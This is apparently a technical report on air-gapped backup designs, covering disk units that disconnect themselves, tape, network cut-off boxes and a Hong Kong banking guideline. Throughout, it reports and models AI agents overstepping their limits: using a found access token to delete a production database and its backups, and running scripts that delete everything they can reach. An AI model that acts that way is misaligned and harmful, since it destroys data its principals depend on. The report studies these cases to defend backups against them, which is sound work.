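The Silent Brick Max Air, made by the Munich company FAST LTA, is a disk unit that disconnects its own disks after a backup. FAST LTA says only a button or a timer on the device can reconnect them, whereas software inside Dell's vault can turn the replication port back on. FAST LTA planned the first deliveries for January 2026. Tape cartridges have long offered similar protection if someone takes them out of the machine.

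### What the unit cuts

The Max Air is a flat box of about 18 kg that stays in a rack and holds twelve hard drives. It works only through a separate machine, the Silent Brick Controller, according to FAST LTA's manual page *The Silent Brick Max Air*. The page lists the parts on the back as power supplies, a fan and connectors for SAS (a standard for cabling disks to a computer), with no network port. A SAS cable connects the unit to the controller, through a switch if there are several units (FAST LTA's *Wiring of the Silent Brick Max (Air)*).

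The controller has the network connection. It presents the disks to backup software as a shared folder, as object storage like Amazon's S3, or as a virtual tape library, which responds to commands as a tape machine would.

The unit cuts the path between the disks and the controller. Heckel (2026), on the maker's *Hardware* web page, describes the "Eject" function as a galvanic disconnection of the drives from the system, which leaves no electrical path between them. He does not specify whether the break is in the data lines, the disks' power supply or both. FAST LTA's *Silent Bricks* (2026) describes the unit as disconnecting "from the network", which is misleading because the unit has no network connection of its own and the controller stays on the network.

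An intruder can still log in to the controller while the Max Air's disks are disconnected, and any other storage attached to the controller stays reachable.

### What starts the disconnection

A command disconnects the storage, and Heckel says a company can automate it, for example to run after each backup job. By his account, no command can reconnect the storage, so even the controller's administrator would have to walk to the device or wait for the timer.

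Ejecting the disks after each backup protects them well, but this design does nothing to ensure that the eject happens. If an agent removes the last step from the backup script, or if a job hangs before it finishes, the disks stay connected. Nobody would notice from the backups, which would keep succeeding. A company should therefore get an alert whenever the disks fail to disconnect after a nightly backup.

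Staff also need to know whether "offline" means that the storage is electrically disconnected. In FAST LTA's *Manage SNAS Units*, another page of the manual, an administrator can set a volume offline with one button and online again with another, which is a logical gap at best. When the unit acts as a virtual tape library, the backup software's export command takes it offline, but FAST LTA's *Managing Virtual Tape Libraries* does not specify whether this also breaks the electrical connection. A simple test is to run the normal backup, log in to the controller with full rights and try to bring the disks back, which should fail if they are physically disconnected.

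### Button or timer

The Max Air has two modes, which staff must select on the device because software cannot change them. In manual mode, the disks stay disconnected until somebody presses the button. In timer mode, they reconnect automatically after a set period, measured by a clock inside the unit. Heckel calls this clock "tamper-proof". If it is independent of the controller and of network time, an agent cannot shorten the wait by changing the date.

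Timer mode may not be available yet. In March 2026, Heckel promised timed reconnection in the software version due that autumn. FAST LTA's release notes, *Version 2.67* (2026), are marked October 2026 and list support for the Max Air and its air gap, but do not mention timed reconnection. Other pages on the maker's website already describe the automatic cycle as a working feature, so a buyer should ask for a demonstration.

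The disconnection period has to leave some slack before the next backup. Suppose the nightly backup starts at 22:00 and copies 10 TB in 2 hours 13 minutes, as in the earlier example of a 10 Gb/s link. The disks disconnect at 00:13 and, with a 21-hour timer, reconnect at 21:13, 47 minutes before the next backup. If a backup runs until 01:30 one night, the disks reconnect at 22:30 and are still disconnected when the next job starts at 22:00.

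If an employee presses the button at 17:00 before going home, the disks stay connected until 00:13, or 30% of the day. Starting the copy as soon as somebody presses the button cuts this to 9.3%, but the copy then runs during working hours, when agents are probably busiest.

If an agent makes a single error while the disks are disconnected, the backup is safe in both timer and button mode. The modes differ when the agent is still active at the next connection. Suppose that at 03:00 on a Saturday, an agent's faulty script starts deleting everything it can reach. The timer reconnects the disks at 21:13 that evening, when nobody is in the building, and the script deletes the backup too. With the button, the disks stay disconnected until Monday afternoon, and by then staff have probably noticed that their files are gone. The newest copy is from Friday night, so the company loses any weekend work.

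The table extends the earlier risk calculation to the two modes. It keeps the 0.5% yearly chance of an attempt to delete every copy and the 1% chance of an ordinary loss, and assumes the disks have no retention lock. An agent that starts while the disks are connected deletes the backup at once. One that starts while they are disconnected and stays active for a full day is still running when the next connection is due. The timer always connects the disks, which gives the agent access. With the button, the table assumes that one time in five staff press it because they haven't noticed the damage, and otherwise they leave the disks disconnected.

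| Arrangement | Connected per day | Yearly risk of losing everything, from a brief mistake | The same, from an agent active for a full day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21-hour timer | 3 h (12.5%) | 0.067% | 0.50% |
| Button, pressed at 17:00 for a 22:00 backup | 7 h 13 min (30%) | 0.154% | 0.223% |
| Button, pressed as the copy starts | 2 h 13 min (9.3%) | 0.051% | 0.141% |

The one-in-five figure is a guess, and the button's advantage depends on it. If staff press the button every day without checking anything first, it works no better than a timer. A short checklist beside the device would help staff confirm, for example, that last night's production data is still there and that no agent is running a bulk job. Neither mode stops an intruder who hides until the next connection, as the attackers at CloudNordic probably could have.

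The timer may also delay a restore, because it is unclear whether the button can end a timed disconnection early. Heckel writes that in timer mode the disconnection can "also" end automatically, which suggests that the button still works. But FAST LTA's *Silent Brick Storage Media* gives the switch as the way out of manual mode and the timeout as the way out of timer mode. This hardly matters with a one-day timer, but FAST LTA also suggests 30-day rotations, and a company that needed its data on day two might have to wait four weeks. It should test the button before relying on the unit.

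### What an administrator can do while the disks are connected

During a backup, the Max Air is ordinary storage. According to the manual, an administrator who has removed a volume's shares can delete the volume and all its data by clicking a button and typing "Yes". An agent can type "Yes" as easily as a person can, so this is not the kind of confirmation Crane asked for after the PocketOS deletion.

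Agents may also have a legitimate reason to use the controller. FAST LTA's *Control via the API* explains how scripts can monitor the system, create snapshots and clean up old ones, and an IT team might well give that job to an agent. If the company separates its management and data networks, these commands work only through the management port, so an agent whose machine reaches only the data network cannot send them.

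The controller can take snapshots automatically and keep them for up to 90 days, which the manual calls "immutability". The snapshots protect against overwritten files, but they belong to the volume, so deleting the volume and its data presumably deletes them too, as happened to the volume backups at PocketOS.

Backups also need separate logins, as one customer's experience shows. FAST LTA's *Your backup won't survive the attack* reports that HAHN Automation Group managed access to its backups through the same Active Directory as its production systems, and had to redesign this after a ransomware incident. It now has a separate recovery zone with its own logins and keeps backups on Silent Bricks. FAST LTA does not say that HAHN uses the Max Air, so the case supports separate logins more than it supports the unit.

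### The maker's three conditions

Heckel (2026), in *Ransomware Protection*, sets three conditions for a genuine air gap:

1. The system has no active network connection after the backup.
2. It has no addressable network interface while offline. A system with an IP address behind a firewall does not qualify.
3. Hardware enforces the separation, and a compromised system cannot reverse it.

The Max Air's disks meet these conditions better than the system around them.

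| Condition | The disks | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No active network connection | Met once the eject has taken place | Software starts the eject, so a failed script can leave the disks connected |
| No addressable interface | Met, since the unit has no network port | The controller keeps its address and its login page |
| Hardware enforces it | Met in manual mode, on the maker's word | In timer mode the gap ends on schedule, whatever is happening in production |

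Dell's vault would fail the third condition because software turns on its port. The Max Air has a hardware gap in both modes while its disks are disconnected.

FAST LTA goes further in *Air Gap* (Heckel, 2026), which calls physical separation the only measure that works against an attacker with full domain administrator rights. But a retention lock in compliance mode would also reject that attacker's delete commands, and Heckel's objection to locks is strongest against governance mode. He also says the automated cycle carries "no risk of human error", although people write the scripts, set the timer and decide which data to back up.

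A power cut is also worth testing, because some switches return to a default position when they lose power. Staff can disconnect the disks, unplug the unit, plug it back in and check that the controller still cannot detect the disks.

### Tape on a shelf and tape in a library

A tape cartridge has no electronics that a network could reach. A person or a robot has to put it in a drive before it can be read or written. No command can therefore reach a cartridge on a shelf, and this protection doesn't depend on a timer or relay working correctly.

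Larger companies keep their cartridges in a tape library, a cabinet with storage slots, a few drives and a robot that moves cartridges between them. IBM advertises its Diamondback tape library as having an air gap "by design". That is true of a cartridge in its slot, but an agent with the right login could have the robot load the cartridge and overwrite it.

The word "eject" can confuse people who work with both kinds of storage. On the Max Air, it means disconnecting the disks. In Veeam's backup software, it means that the robot moves the cartridge from the drive to a slot, where the tape "stays in the library and is online" (Veeam's *Ejecting Tapes*). To get a cartridge out, staff use a different command, export, which moves it to a mail slot (Veeam's *Exporting Tapes*), but it stays inside the machine until someone collects it.

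The robot does slow an agent down. If a library had 1,000 cartridges and four drives, and each cartridge took five minutes to fetch, erase and return, erasing all of them would take almost 21 hours, compared with nine seconds for the PocketOS volume. Somebody might notice in that time. The agent could damage the backup software's catalogue much faster, but the data would still be on the tapes, and staff could rebuild the catalogue by reading them.

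Tape also has a protection during restores that the Max Air lacks, going by the maker's description. A cartridge has a switch that stops drives from writing to it. If staff set the switch before loading the cartridge, they can restore from it without an agent still running in the network being able to change the tape. Drives also refuse to overwrite write-once cartridges. Once the Max Air's disks are reconnected, they behave like any other backup store, so staff should find and stop the agent before they press the button.

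### How long a restore takes

Heckel gives typical restore times of 4 to 8 hours for disk systems like the Silent Brick and 24 to 96 hours for tape. Both ranges depend on the amount of data and the number of drives, which he does not state.

The newest generation of the common LTO tape format, LTO-10, stores 30 TB on a standard cartridge and 40 TB on a newer type, before compression. A full-size drive reads up to 400 MB per second. Four drives together read 1.6 GB per second, so 100 TB takes

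100 × 10¹² / (1.6 × 10⁹) = 62,500 seconds

or 17 hours 22 minutes. This assumes that the data is spread evenly over the four drives. If the backup software filled one cartridge before starting the next, some drives finish early and the restore waits for the fullest cartridge.

| How the 100 TB is stored | Reading time |
|---|---|
| Four cartridges with 25 TB each, four drives | 17 h 22 min |
| Three full 30 TB cartridges and one with 10 TB, four drives | 20 h 50 min |
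| Two full 40 TB cartridges and one with 20 TB, four drives | 27 h 47 min |
| Any of these, with one drive | 69 h 27 min |

These times leave out fetching the cartridges from another building, loading them and winding to the right place. With four drives and evenly spread data, tape takes less time than the lower end of Heckel's range, but with one drive its time falls well within that range.

Restoring 100 TB from the Max Air would take about half as long as from four tape drives. The technical data in FAST LTA's manual, *Silent Brick Max Air*, lists a SAS connection of 2 × 12 Gb/s, or 3 GB per second, so the restore would take at least 9 hours 16 minutes. Twelve hard drives reading perhaps 250 MB per second each would reach about the same rate. In 4 to 8 hours, one unit could return between 43 and 86 TB, so the claim is plausible for a medium-sized company but not for 100 TB from a single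 unit. Over a 10 Gb/s network, restoring 100 TB would take more than 22 hours from either disk or tape.

Copying the data is only part of a recovery. The same page where Heckel promises 4 to 8 hours also has a timeline for a ransomware attack, in which staff restore critical systems between hours 8 and 24 and finish everything between days 2 and 7. HAHN expects to restore its critical systems within a few days. Recovery from an agent's mistake should be faster because there is no malware to look for.

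Disk has a clearer advantage in small restores. If an agent deletes one folder, a disk can read the backup copy immediately, while a tape drive has to wind to it first. Small mistakes like this are probably far more common than losing everything.

### Forgotten swaps and unreadable cartridges

Tape on a shelf costs little to keep, but someone has to handle it for each backup. FAST LTA's *Air Gap as a Resilience Layer* (2026) warns that a copy process which "depends on a person walking media to a vault" gets skipped under pressure. FAST LTA sells an alternative and gives no figures, but the warning is plausible.

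Missing an occasional tape swap does little harm. If an employee forgets the daily swap 5% of the time, independently each day, the chance of at least one missed swap in 20 working days is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But the chance that the last two swaps were both missed is only 0.25% on any given day, so the newest tape is rarely more than a day behind schedule.

The independence assumption fails when the employee takes a two-week holiday without a replacement, or leaves the company and nobody takes over the task. Every swap is then missed for the same reason, and the newest cartridge on the shelf may be weeks old when somebody needs it. Alerting a second person after two missed swaps would be a simple way to catch this. The Max Air has the same weakness in manual mode, since somebody has to press the button. The timer removes that weakness, but it reconnects the storage even if an agent is still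 running.

Cartridges can also become unreadable or go missing. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance of being unreadable. A restore that needs four of them then has a 3.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁴) of failing at least in part. With a second set of four, the restore fails only if both copies of the same cartridge are unreadable, which has a probability of about 0.04%. A company can estimate its own rate from regular test restores. A lost cartridge can also expose data unless the company encrypted it.

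The Max Air handles failed disks automatically. As a shared folder, it uses triple parity, extra data that lets the unit survive the loss of any three of its twelve disks. The maker takes four disks from each of three production batches to avoid drives failing together. A fault that destroyed all four disks from one batch would still exceed what triple parity covers, but the data would survive in virtual tape mode, which has four redundancies.

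The Silent Brick Max Air normally sits a few metres from its controller, so a fire in that room would destroy both. For a copy that can be moved elsewhere, FAST LTA sells the Silent Brick Pro, a removable storage module the size of a paperback that holds up to 96 TB and slides into the company's newer controller. Someone has to take the module out and carry it to a safe, and as with tape, people can forget to swap it or lose it.

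## Goldilock FireBreak: cutting the cable when an alarm is raised

FireBreak, from the British company Goldilock Secure, is a box that connects or disconnects network cables on command. The Silent Brick Max Air disconnects its own disks after each backup, while FireBreak works on other makers' equipment and can cut a live connection at any moment, for example when monitoring software raises an alarm. Cutting a connection immediately, instead of waiting for the access window to end, is called severing.

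### The case for hardware

Michael Vallas, Goldilock's field chief technology officer, argued for such devices in a 2026 article for Professional Security magazine. He says the 3-2-1 rule fails if a compromised agent inside the network can still reach the "offline" copy. He wants hardware to control access to that copy, so that no software command can override the restrictions.

Vallas also thinks that companies respond too slowly. Staff review an alert, confirm it and escalate it, and by then an agent may already have reached the backups. He therefore wants monitoring software to detect trouble and hardware to disconnect production databases and backups as soon as an alert appears. He calls this an "air gap on demand".

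Goldilock sells the hardware that Vallas recommends. His point about the 3-2-1 rule still holds, but his remedy combines two measures. Keeping a copy disconnected protects it before anything goes wrong, while cutting the connection protects it only if the alarm comes in time. Cutting the connection would not have helped in the PocketOS case, his main example.

### What the box does

FireBreak is a rack-mounted unit whose ports work in pairs, one for the cable from the network and the other for the cable to the protected machine. A relay (an electrically operated switch) connects or disconnects the two. Data passes through these ports as it would through a plain cable, so they have no network address for an intruder to find. Brookcourt Solutions' *Information Systems and Network Segregation Service* (2026), a reseller's description, lists copper versions with 4 or 12 ports and optical-fibre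 versions with 2 or 4.

Goldilock's earlier models could be controlled by text message. *First-rate cyber defence at the flick of a switch*, a UK government news story from February 2024, describes Drawbridge, which Goldilock developed with defence funding. An operator could control it by text message with a one-time password, or through a browser on a separate network. According to the product directory CybersecTools, ordinary users of another model, TruAirgap, could switch ports only by text message from an approved number, and administrators had to plug into the back of the device.

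FireBreak cuts the connection when a firewall or another security tool sends the command. In *You Cannot Hack What Is Not Connected*, an episode of the cable installers' podcast Let's Talk Cabling!, Vallas compares it to a light switch, which works the same whether or not there is a bulb. FireBreak cannot recognise an attack itself, so it can be no better at spotting a rogue agent than the tools the customer already has.

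### What the tester found

In Computer Weekly's *Securing Your Crown Jewels*, a product tester reports that FireBreak physically separated systems within milliseconds and was simple to connect to other companies' security tools. These findings match Broadband Testing's, which Goldilock quoted when it upgraded the product. In ADS's *Goldilock upgrades its FireBreak network isolation solution* (2025), Broadband Testing's founder, Steve Broadhead, says that FireBreak carried data at full line speed and shut ports automatically when another tool detected a threat.

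The figure in milliseconds covers only the switch. Somebody first has to decide to send the text message, which then usually takes a few seconds to arrive and sometimes much longer. The tester imagines an engineer in a pub who gets a warning about a power station and saves the station with one text. Most of the delay there would come from the engineer noticing the warning and judging whether it was serious.

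Neither account describes an attempt to reconnect a port without permission, or what happened to a backup that was running when the port closed. A company protecting its backups should test both cases.

The tester calls the product unique, and Broadhead knew of no other on the market that physically isolates a network, but the idea is older. *Cellular-call activated, mechanical interrupt device for a wired connection to the Internet* (Ibsies, 2016) is a patent application for a switch that physically breaks an internet connection in response to a phone call.

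### Who can reconnect the cable

The 2025 upgrade gave FireBreak an API, which monitoring software needs in order to cut a cable by itself. But Vallas says on the podcast that the API can switch ports on as well as off. FireBreak uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, like the one the PocketOS agent found. Anyone who controls the monitoring software or has found its token may therefore be able to reconnect the store.

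In SC Media UK's *Break the Link*, Vallas writes that hardware isolation has "No IP address, no exploitable code" and that nobody can tamper with it remotely. This is true of the data ports at most. On the podcast, he says that staff give the management connection an IP address and that Goldilock keeps releasing new firmware, the software that runs on the box. The box never downloads anything itself, which closes one route for a tampered update, so staff have to install each update by hand.

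Goldilock's head of product, Gavin Ray, says on the podcast that the control cable should never mix with other cables. That is sensible, but monitoring software has to watch the production network and also send commands to the box, so the machine it runs on may connect the production and control networks. An agent that maintains that machine could then use the connection to reach the box. Dorado Software (2025) announced FireControl, a product that combines Goldilock's hardware with Dorado's network management software. It is convenient for a company with many sites, but a single stolen login might reconnect the backup stores at all of them.

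| How a port can reconnect | What it takes | Could an agent inside the network do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody uses the management port at the box | Physical access and a login | No |
| Text message | An approved number and a one-time password | Only if it can use the phone or messaging account |
| API | A token and a route to the management connection | Yes, if it finds both |
| Timeout | A setting made in advance | Not directly, but the port reconnects while the agent is still active |
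| Power returns after a cut | A port set to "connected" after power loss | Yes, if it controls the power supply |

FireBreak provides no hardware gap against an agent that has both the token and the route. The older text-message control was slower but harder for an agent to misuse, unless the company sent its texts through an online service that the agent could log in to.

The safest arrangement would give the monitoring software a token that can disconnect a port but not reconnect it. Goldilock's brochure *Firebreak for HealthCare* advertises adjustable access levels for users and devices but does not specify whether they can separate the two commands. A customer can find out by trying to reconnect a port with the monitoring software's token. If the port reconnects, staff can unplug the cable by hand after each automatic disconnection and plug it back in once they have dealt with the cause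 of the alarm.

A port can return to its previous state after a set time, which is useful when staff open it for a backup and forget to close it. This timeout also needs care, because after an alarm it reconnects the store whether or not the agent has stopped, as the Max Air's timer does.

Goldilock Secure's *Formal endorsement of submission on proposed enhancements to the CIRMP Rules* (2026), written for an Australian government consultation, recommends reconnecting only after integrity checks and explicit authorisation. For a backup store, a person should give that authorisation through a channel that the monitoring software cannot use.

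### The timing condition

Severing saves data only if

detection time + decision time + switching time < damage time

The security writer Winn Schwartau developed this way of measuring security in the 1990s and described it in the journal article *Time-based security explained* (1998). His version is P > D + R, where P is how long the protection holds, D is the time to detect an attack and R is the time to react. He compares a network to a jewellery shop whose window breaks at once, so the shop's losses depend on how much thieves can carry off before the police arrive.

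In an article for Cyber Defense Magazine, Schwartau gives a network example in which the alarm takes 10 seconds, notifying someone takes 2 minutes, that person takes 5 minutes to reach a place where they can act, and fixing the problem takes 2 minutes. The total is 9 minutes 10 seconds, though he notes that notification alone can take up to 64 hours.

A remote switch saves the time spent walking and most of the time spent on the fix. An automatic switch also saves the time spent waiting for a person. Suppose malware is encrypting a 20 TB backup store at 1 GB per second, which would take about five and a half hours in total. The table uses Schwartau's times and, for the remote cut, assumes that the person acts as soon as the message arrives.

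| Response | Time until the cut | Data encrypted by then | Share of the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody goes to the equipment | 9 min 10 s | 550 GB | 2.75% |
| Somebody cuts the link remotely | 2 min 10 s | 130 GB | 0.65% |
| Software cuts the link | 10 s | 10 GB | 0.05% |

The malware encrypts data slowly enough that even someone who has to walk over and disconnect the cable saves more than 97% of it. Remote switching matters more when nobody is nearby. Steve Brodie, Goldilock's chief revenue officer, mentions on the podcast a plant so large that staff need two hours to cross it. In that time, the malware would encrypt 7.2 TB, or 36% of the store.

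These figures overstate the protection. Some ransomware encrypts only part of each file, which is enough to make it unusable. Encrypting a tenth of each file can spoil the whole store in 33 minutes, and raises the loss with a person on foot from 2.75% to 27.5%. The ten-second alarm is also optimistic for an agent with valid credentials, because its activity looks like ordinary work.

### Why a cut would not have saved PocketOS

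The agent deleted PocketOS's data in nine seconds, less than the ten seconds that Schwartau allows for the alarm alone. A faster alarm would not have helped much, because the agent sent a single request, and cutting PocketOS's internet connection after Railway received it would not have stopped the deletion. The alarm would have had to sound before the agent sent the request, when there was little to detect except an encrypted connection to a service that PocketOS's developers used regularly.

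PocketOS also had no cable to cut, because the equipment was in Railway's data centres. Railway could have installed such switches, but disconnecting a storage machine might have cut off other customers who shared it.

Railway changed the other side of the inequality by lengthening the damage time. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) introduced the 48-hour delay on API deletions, noting that "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database" (curl is a command-line program for sending web requests). The delay is 19,200 times as long as nine seconds and needs no special hardware.

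### Commands the store has already accepted

The same problem can arise on a company's own equipment. Suppose an agent tells a storage system to delete a folder of a million files, which takes ten minutes. If the agent's machine sends a separate command for each file, cutting the link stops the deletion partway. If it sends one command for the whole folder, the storage system keeps deleting after the cut because it already has the command. Staff then have to cancel the job on the storage system itself.

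A cut can also interrupt a backup. The store keeps its power and can finish saving the data it has received, but the newest backup file will be incomplete. This does little harm if the backup software writes each backup to a new file and keeps the old one until the new one is complete. If the software instead updates one large file in place, a cut halfway through can damage the only copy. Cutting the link between a running database and its disks is riskier still. Most databases can recover from a sudden loss of storage by replaying their log of changes, but staff should try this on a test system before they let an alarm cut the link to the real one.

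A company can test how its backups handle a disconnection by closing the port during a trial backup, reopening it, and trying to restore from both the interrupted copy and the previous one. The previous copy should be intact, and the software should mark the interrupted one as incomplete.

### Connected until an alarm, or disconnected until approved

Made in Britain, a trade directory, lists two ways to use TruAirgap: connected mode, where the link stays up until somebody cuts it, and disconnected mode, where it stays down until an authenticated user opens it. FireBreak can work either way, and for a backup store the choice of mode matters more than the speed of the relay.

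In disconnected mode, staff usually have hours to react, while in connected mode they have only until the agent has done its damage. For example, if a store connects for 2 hours 13 minutes a day and an agent goes wrong just after the link closes, staff have 21 hours 47 minutes to find out and cancel the next connection.

Ray advises customers to switch backups on only "for the ten minutes you need them". Ten minutes a day exposes the backup for 0.7% of the day, but at 10 Gb/s that is only long enough to copy 750 GB. A company with 10 TB of daily changes needs 2 hours 13 minutes at that speed.

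The table extends the earlier risk calculation, with the same illustrative figures, to compare a single delete command with eight hours of encryption. It assumes that an alarm always comes too late to stop the delete command but stops the encryption in time in nine cases out of ten, which is a guess. The store counts as lost if the encryption reaches it and no alarm stops the encryption in time.

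| Link to the backup store | Yearly risk of losing everything, from one delete command | The same, from eight hours of encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Always connected, no alarm | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Connected until an alarm | 0.5% | 0.055% |
| Connected 2 h 13 min a day, no alarm | 0.051% | 0.216% |
| Connected 2 h 13 min a day, cut on an alarm | 0.051% | 0.026% |

An alarm does nothing against a mistake like the PocketOS agent's, but disconnecting the store for most of the day cuts that risk to about a tenth. Against slow encryption, the alarm helps more than scheduled disconnection, and using both works best. A company that worries mainly about an agent's mistake should therefore start with a disconnected store and add the alarm for the access window.

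### False alarms and the cost of going dark

Brodie describes two policies on the podcast. A company can wait until the alerts reach a certain number, or it can cut the connection at the first sign of anything odd. The second policy reacts sooner but cuts the connection unnecessarily more often.

Real attempts to destroy every copy are rare, so false alarms will trigger almost all automatic cuts. Suppose the monitoring software raises one false alarm a month and never misses a real attempt. With the yearly chance of 0.5%, there is on average one real attempt every 200 years and 2,400 false alarms in that time, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 0.04%.

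Whether to cut anyway depends on what the cut costs. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the loss that a cut would prevent and *C* the cost of the cut, cutting pays when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose disconnecting a system during a real attack prevents a $2 million loss. If disconnecting an online shop for an hour costs $20,000 in sales, it is worthwhile only when the alarm has at least a 1% chance of being real, and 0.04% is far below that. If disconnecting the backup store costs $200 in staff time to check it and rerun a backup, the threshold is 0.01%, so disconnecting is worthwhile. These amounts are illustrative, but in most companies disconnecting the backup store costs far less than disconnecting the systems that customers use.

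Vallas recommends automatically disconnecting both production databases and backups. He also concedes that a business never wants to turn off the systems it depends on, unless waiting would do more damage than an hour or a day offline. On these figures, a company should disconnect its backup link automatically and let a person decide whether to disconnect production, unless its alarms are much more reliable than the one in this example.

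Requiring two different alarms would reduce false cuts. If each alarm independently goes off by mistake once a month, both will go off within ten minutes of each other only about once in 180 years. However, if the second alarm comes ten minutes after the first, malware that encrypts 1 GB per second can encrypt 600 GB in between. The alarms may also not be independent, since an agent's large but legitimate clean-up job could set off both.

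Uncertainty also delays people. Goldilock Secure's submission lists it, along with operational risk and governance constraints, among the reasons companies respond late. It suggests deciding in advance which conditions justify a cut and who has the authority to order one. Schwartau gives similar advice, having seen companies come almost to a halt during an attack because they had no agreed procedure. If an agent is working at night, the employee on duty therefore needs permission to cut the link without waking a manager.

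### Attackers who provoke cuts

An attacker can use an automatic cut to stop backups from running. Suppose an intruder learns that twenty failed logins in a minute disconnect the backup store, and produces them every evening at 22:00, just as the backup starts. After two weeks, the intruder destroys the live data. The cuts have kept the old copies safe, but the company loses two weeks of work instead of a day.

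Reconnecting the store automatically after each cut would keep the backups current, but the intruder could wait for the reconnection and then attack the store. Leaving it disconnected is better, provided somebody investigates each cut.

Cuts to production are easier to abuse. If failed logins from the internet can disconnect an online shop, anybody can take it offline without breaking in. Signals that an outsider can produce at will should not trigger a cut to production.

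An agent could cause the same trouble by accident. If it reorganises thousands of files every night and the monitoring software flags this as ransomware, the backup link will go down every night. Staff may then raise the alarm threshold until the cuts stop, and the alarm may miss real damage. Moving the agent's job to another time or pausing it during the backup solves the problem without weakening the alarm.

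In both cases, the newest copy keeps getting older. A daily check of its age, run on a system the agent cannot edit, would reveal the problem by the second day. Staff can then use FireBreak to cut the production network off from the internet and from the machines that run agents, while leaving the backup link connected. Once they have checked the live data, they can make a fresh copy before reconnecting the rest.

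## Hong Kong's guideline for a third, disconnected bank backup

Since 2021, Hong Kong's banks have had less freedom than most companies to decide whether to disconnect a backup. That year their regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), began urging them to keep a Secure Tertiary Data Backup, a third copy of their critical data that is separate from both the live systems and the ordinary backups.

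### Who wrote it and what banks had to do

The HKMA was worried about malware that ruins live data and backups in the same attack, as happened at CloudNordic in 2023. It invited the Hong Kong Association of Banks to write a guideline for local conditions and cited Sheltered Harbor, a US scheme, as a precedent. The association set up a task force, consulted its members and issued the guideline on 30 April 2021.

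The HKMA's circular *Secure Tertiary Data Backup* (18 May 2021) asked every bank to "critically assess the need" for such a backup but did not order any bank to build one. Retail banks and foreign branches with significant operations in Hong Kong had until 30 November to report their conclusions. A local bank's board had to endorse its report, and a foreign branch's head office or regional headquarters had to scrutinize the branch's report.

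*Cyber Updates* (Kwok, 2021), a set of slides from the consultancy Deloitte, outlines the procedure. Each bank used a list of risk criteria and qualitative factors to assess whether it needed the backup. Banks that received strong advice to build one then needed an independent assessment against the guideline's eight principles. The table combines Kwok's summary with the wording in *三重安全数据备份 (STDB) 指南*, a Chinese-language brochure from the backup vendor Veritas.

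| Principle | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| Governance model | Assess whether it needs the backup, and have senior managers supervise it |
| Identification of critical data | Decide which data its most important services depend on, and review the list regularly |
| Data quality | Keep the data accurate, complete and unalterable |
| Critical data lifecycle management | Store, check and manage the data securely throughout its life |
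| Data extraction and ingestion | Encrypt the data on its way to the store, and transfer all of it on schedule |
| Secure repository | Add files to the store securely, and confirm with a message that they arrived |
| Restoration planning | Maintain plans and step-by-step instructions for a restore |
| Restoration validation and drills | Check that the data restores accurately, and practise |

The requirement to disconnect the store is in a separate list of nine characteristics, not in the eight principles as Veritas words them. The confirmation message even needs a path out of the store, like the emailed job reports from Dell's vault.

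### The characteristics that affect reachability

In *9 considerations for Hong Kong banks to address the STDB Guidelines*, written for the security vendor Thales, Lam (2021) lists the considerations as immutable, survivable, air-gapped, secure, controlled, verifiable, assurance, heterogeneous and high-performance.

Lam describes an air-gapped store as disconnected "logically and/or physically" from the rest of the bank's systems, including its disaster recovery site, so a logical air gap alone meets this definition.

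A survivable store stays usable when an attacker controls the bank's infrastructure. Staff must be able to recover its contents without relying on anything the attacker might have compromised. Maersk's ordinary backups would have failed this test if, as Banks said, the index of their contents was on an infected server. A store whose only logins come from the production network's user directory would also fail.

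The controlled and verifiable characteristics concern the data. Checks during backup and restore should give reasonable assurance that the contents are complete, accurate and free of malware, and later checks should detect tampering. How well these checks catch an agent's mistake depends on what the bank compares. Suppose a bank has 400,000 customer accounts and an agent wrongly deletes 30,000 of them at 15:00. That night the backup copies the remaining 370,000, and the copy matches the live database exactly. Comparing it with the previous night's copy would show a drop of 7.5%, far more than customers would close in a day. Lam mentions validating records against the source systems, which would miss this error.

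A heterogeneous store differs in design from the production systems, so one software flaw or misconfiguration does not expose both. As at Maersk, the difference helps against malware but does little against an agent that holds credentials for both systems.

The high-performance characteristic makes it harder to keep the third backup disconnected. Lam includes loading live streaming data in this characteristic, and a store that receives a continuous stream has to stay connected, so its exposure fraction is 100%. A bank could stream to an intermediate store and copy from there to the third backup during a short access window.

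### Which designs would pass

The table applies Lam's wording to designs from the earlier sections. The last column names the characteristic that would give an assessor the most trouble.

| Design | Air-gapped? | Weakest point under the other characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Dell's vault in its own room | Yes, logically | Heterogeneous, because both ends run Data Domain |
| Dell's vault in the bank's ordinary cloud account | Arguably, through firewall rules | Survivable, because an intruder may control the account |
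| Silent Brick Max Air after it ejects its disks | Yes, physically | Immutable, because an administrator can delete the volume while the disks are connected |
| Tape on a shelf | Yes, physically | High-performance |
| Tape left in a robotic library | Doubtful, since the robot obeys commands | Immutable, unless the tapes are write-once |
| FireBreak, disconnected until a person approves | Yes, physically | Depends on the store behind it |
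| FireBreak, connected until an alarm | No | Depends on the store behind it |
| Railway's off-site copy, from a customer's point of view | Yes, logically | Survivable, because the customer cannot start a restore |
| The volume backups that PocketOS lost | No | Immutable |

Vendors interpret the requirement loosely. Veritas treats any off-site copy as an air gap, even one that its software makes by replication. A replica that receives data over a permanent link is not disconnected in any ordinary sense. AWS and the consultancy PwC wrote a white paper to show that a bank can host the backup on Amazon's cloud and satisfy all nine characteristics. AWS sells that storage, so the paper is weak evidence of what the HKMA would accept, but the words "and/or" support its interpretation.

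A design can also pass its assessment and stop complying the next day, if staff wire separate networks together as they did at CloudNordic.

### Could an agent still delete the copy?

Suppose a bank keeps its third copy in a separate cloud account with no network link to the bank's systems. An employee has saved that account's access token on a workstation where an agent works. The agent finds the token, mistakes the account for leftover test storage, and sends a delete request to the provider over the internet.

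The copy was logically disconnected because no route ran between the bank's systems and the store. It was also survivable, since staff could have restored it from any computer. The different software did not block a valid token, and a check for tampering would have revealed the loss but not prevented it. Banks supervised by the HKMA could therefore satisfy the air-gap wording with a copy that an agent inside the network can reach.

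Immutability is the characteristic that would save the data, if the bank has used a retention lock that nobody can override. Lam says the bank should ensure that nobody changes or erases the data during the retention period. Governance mode does not ensure this, because an account's owner can override it. A bank that applied all nine characteristics strictly would keep its copy because of the lock, not the gap. Lam's "two-man rule", which requires two people to act together, would not help, because it guards against starting a recovery by mistake.

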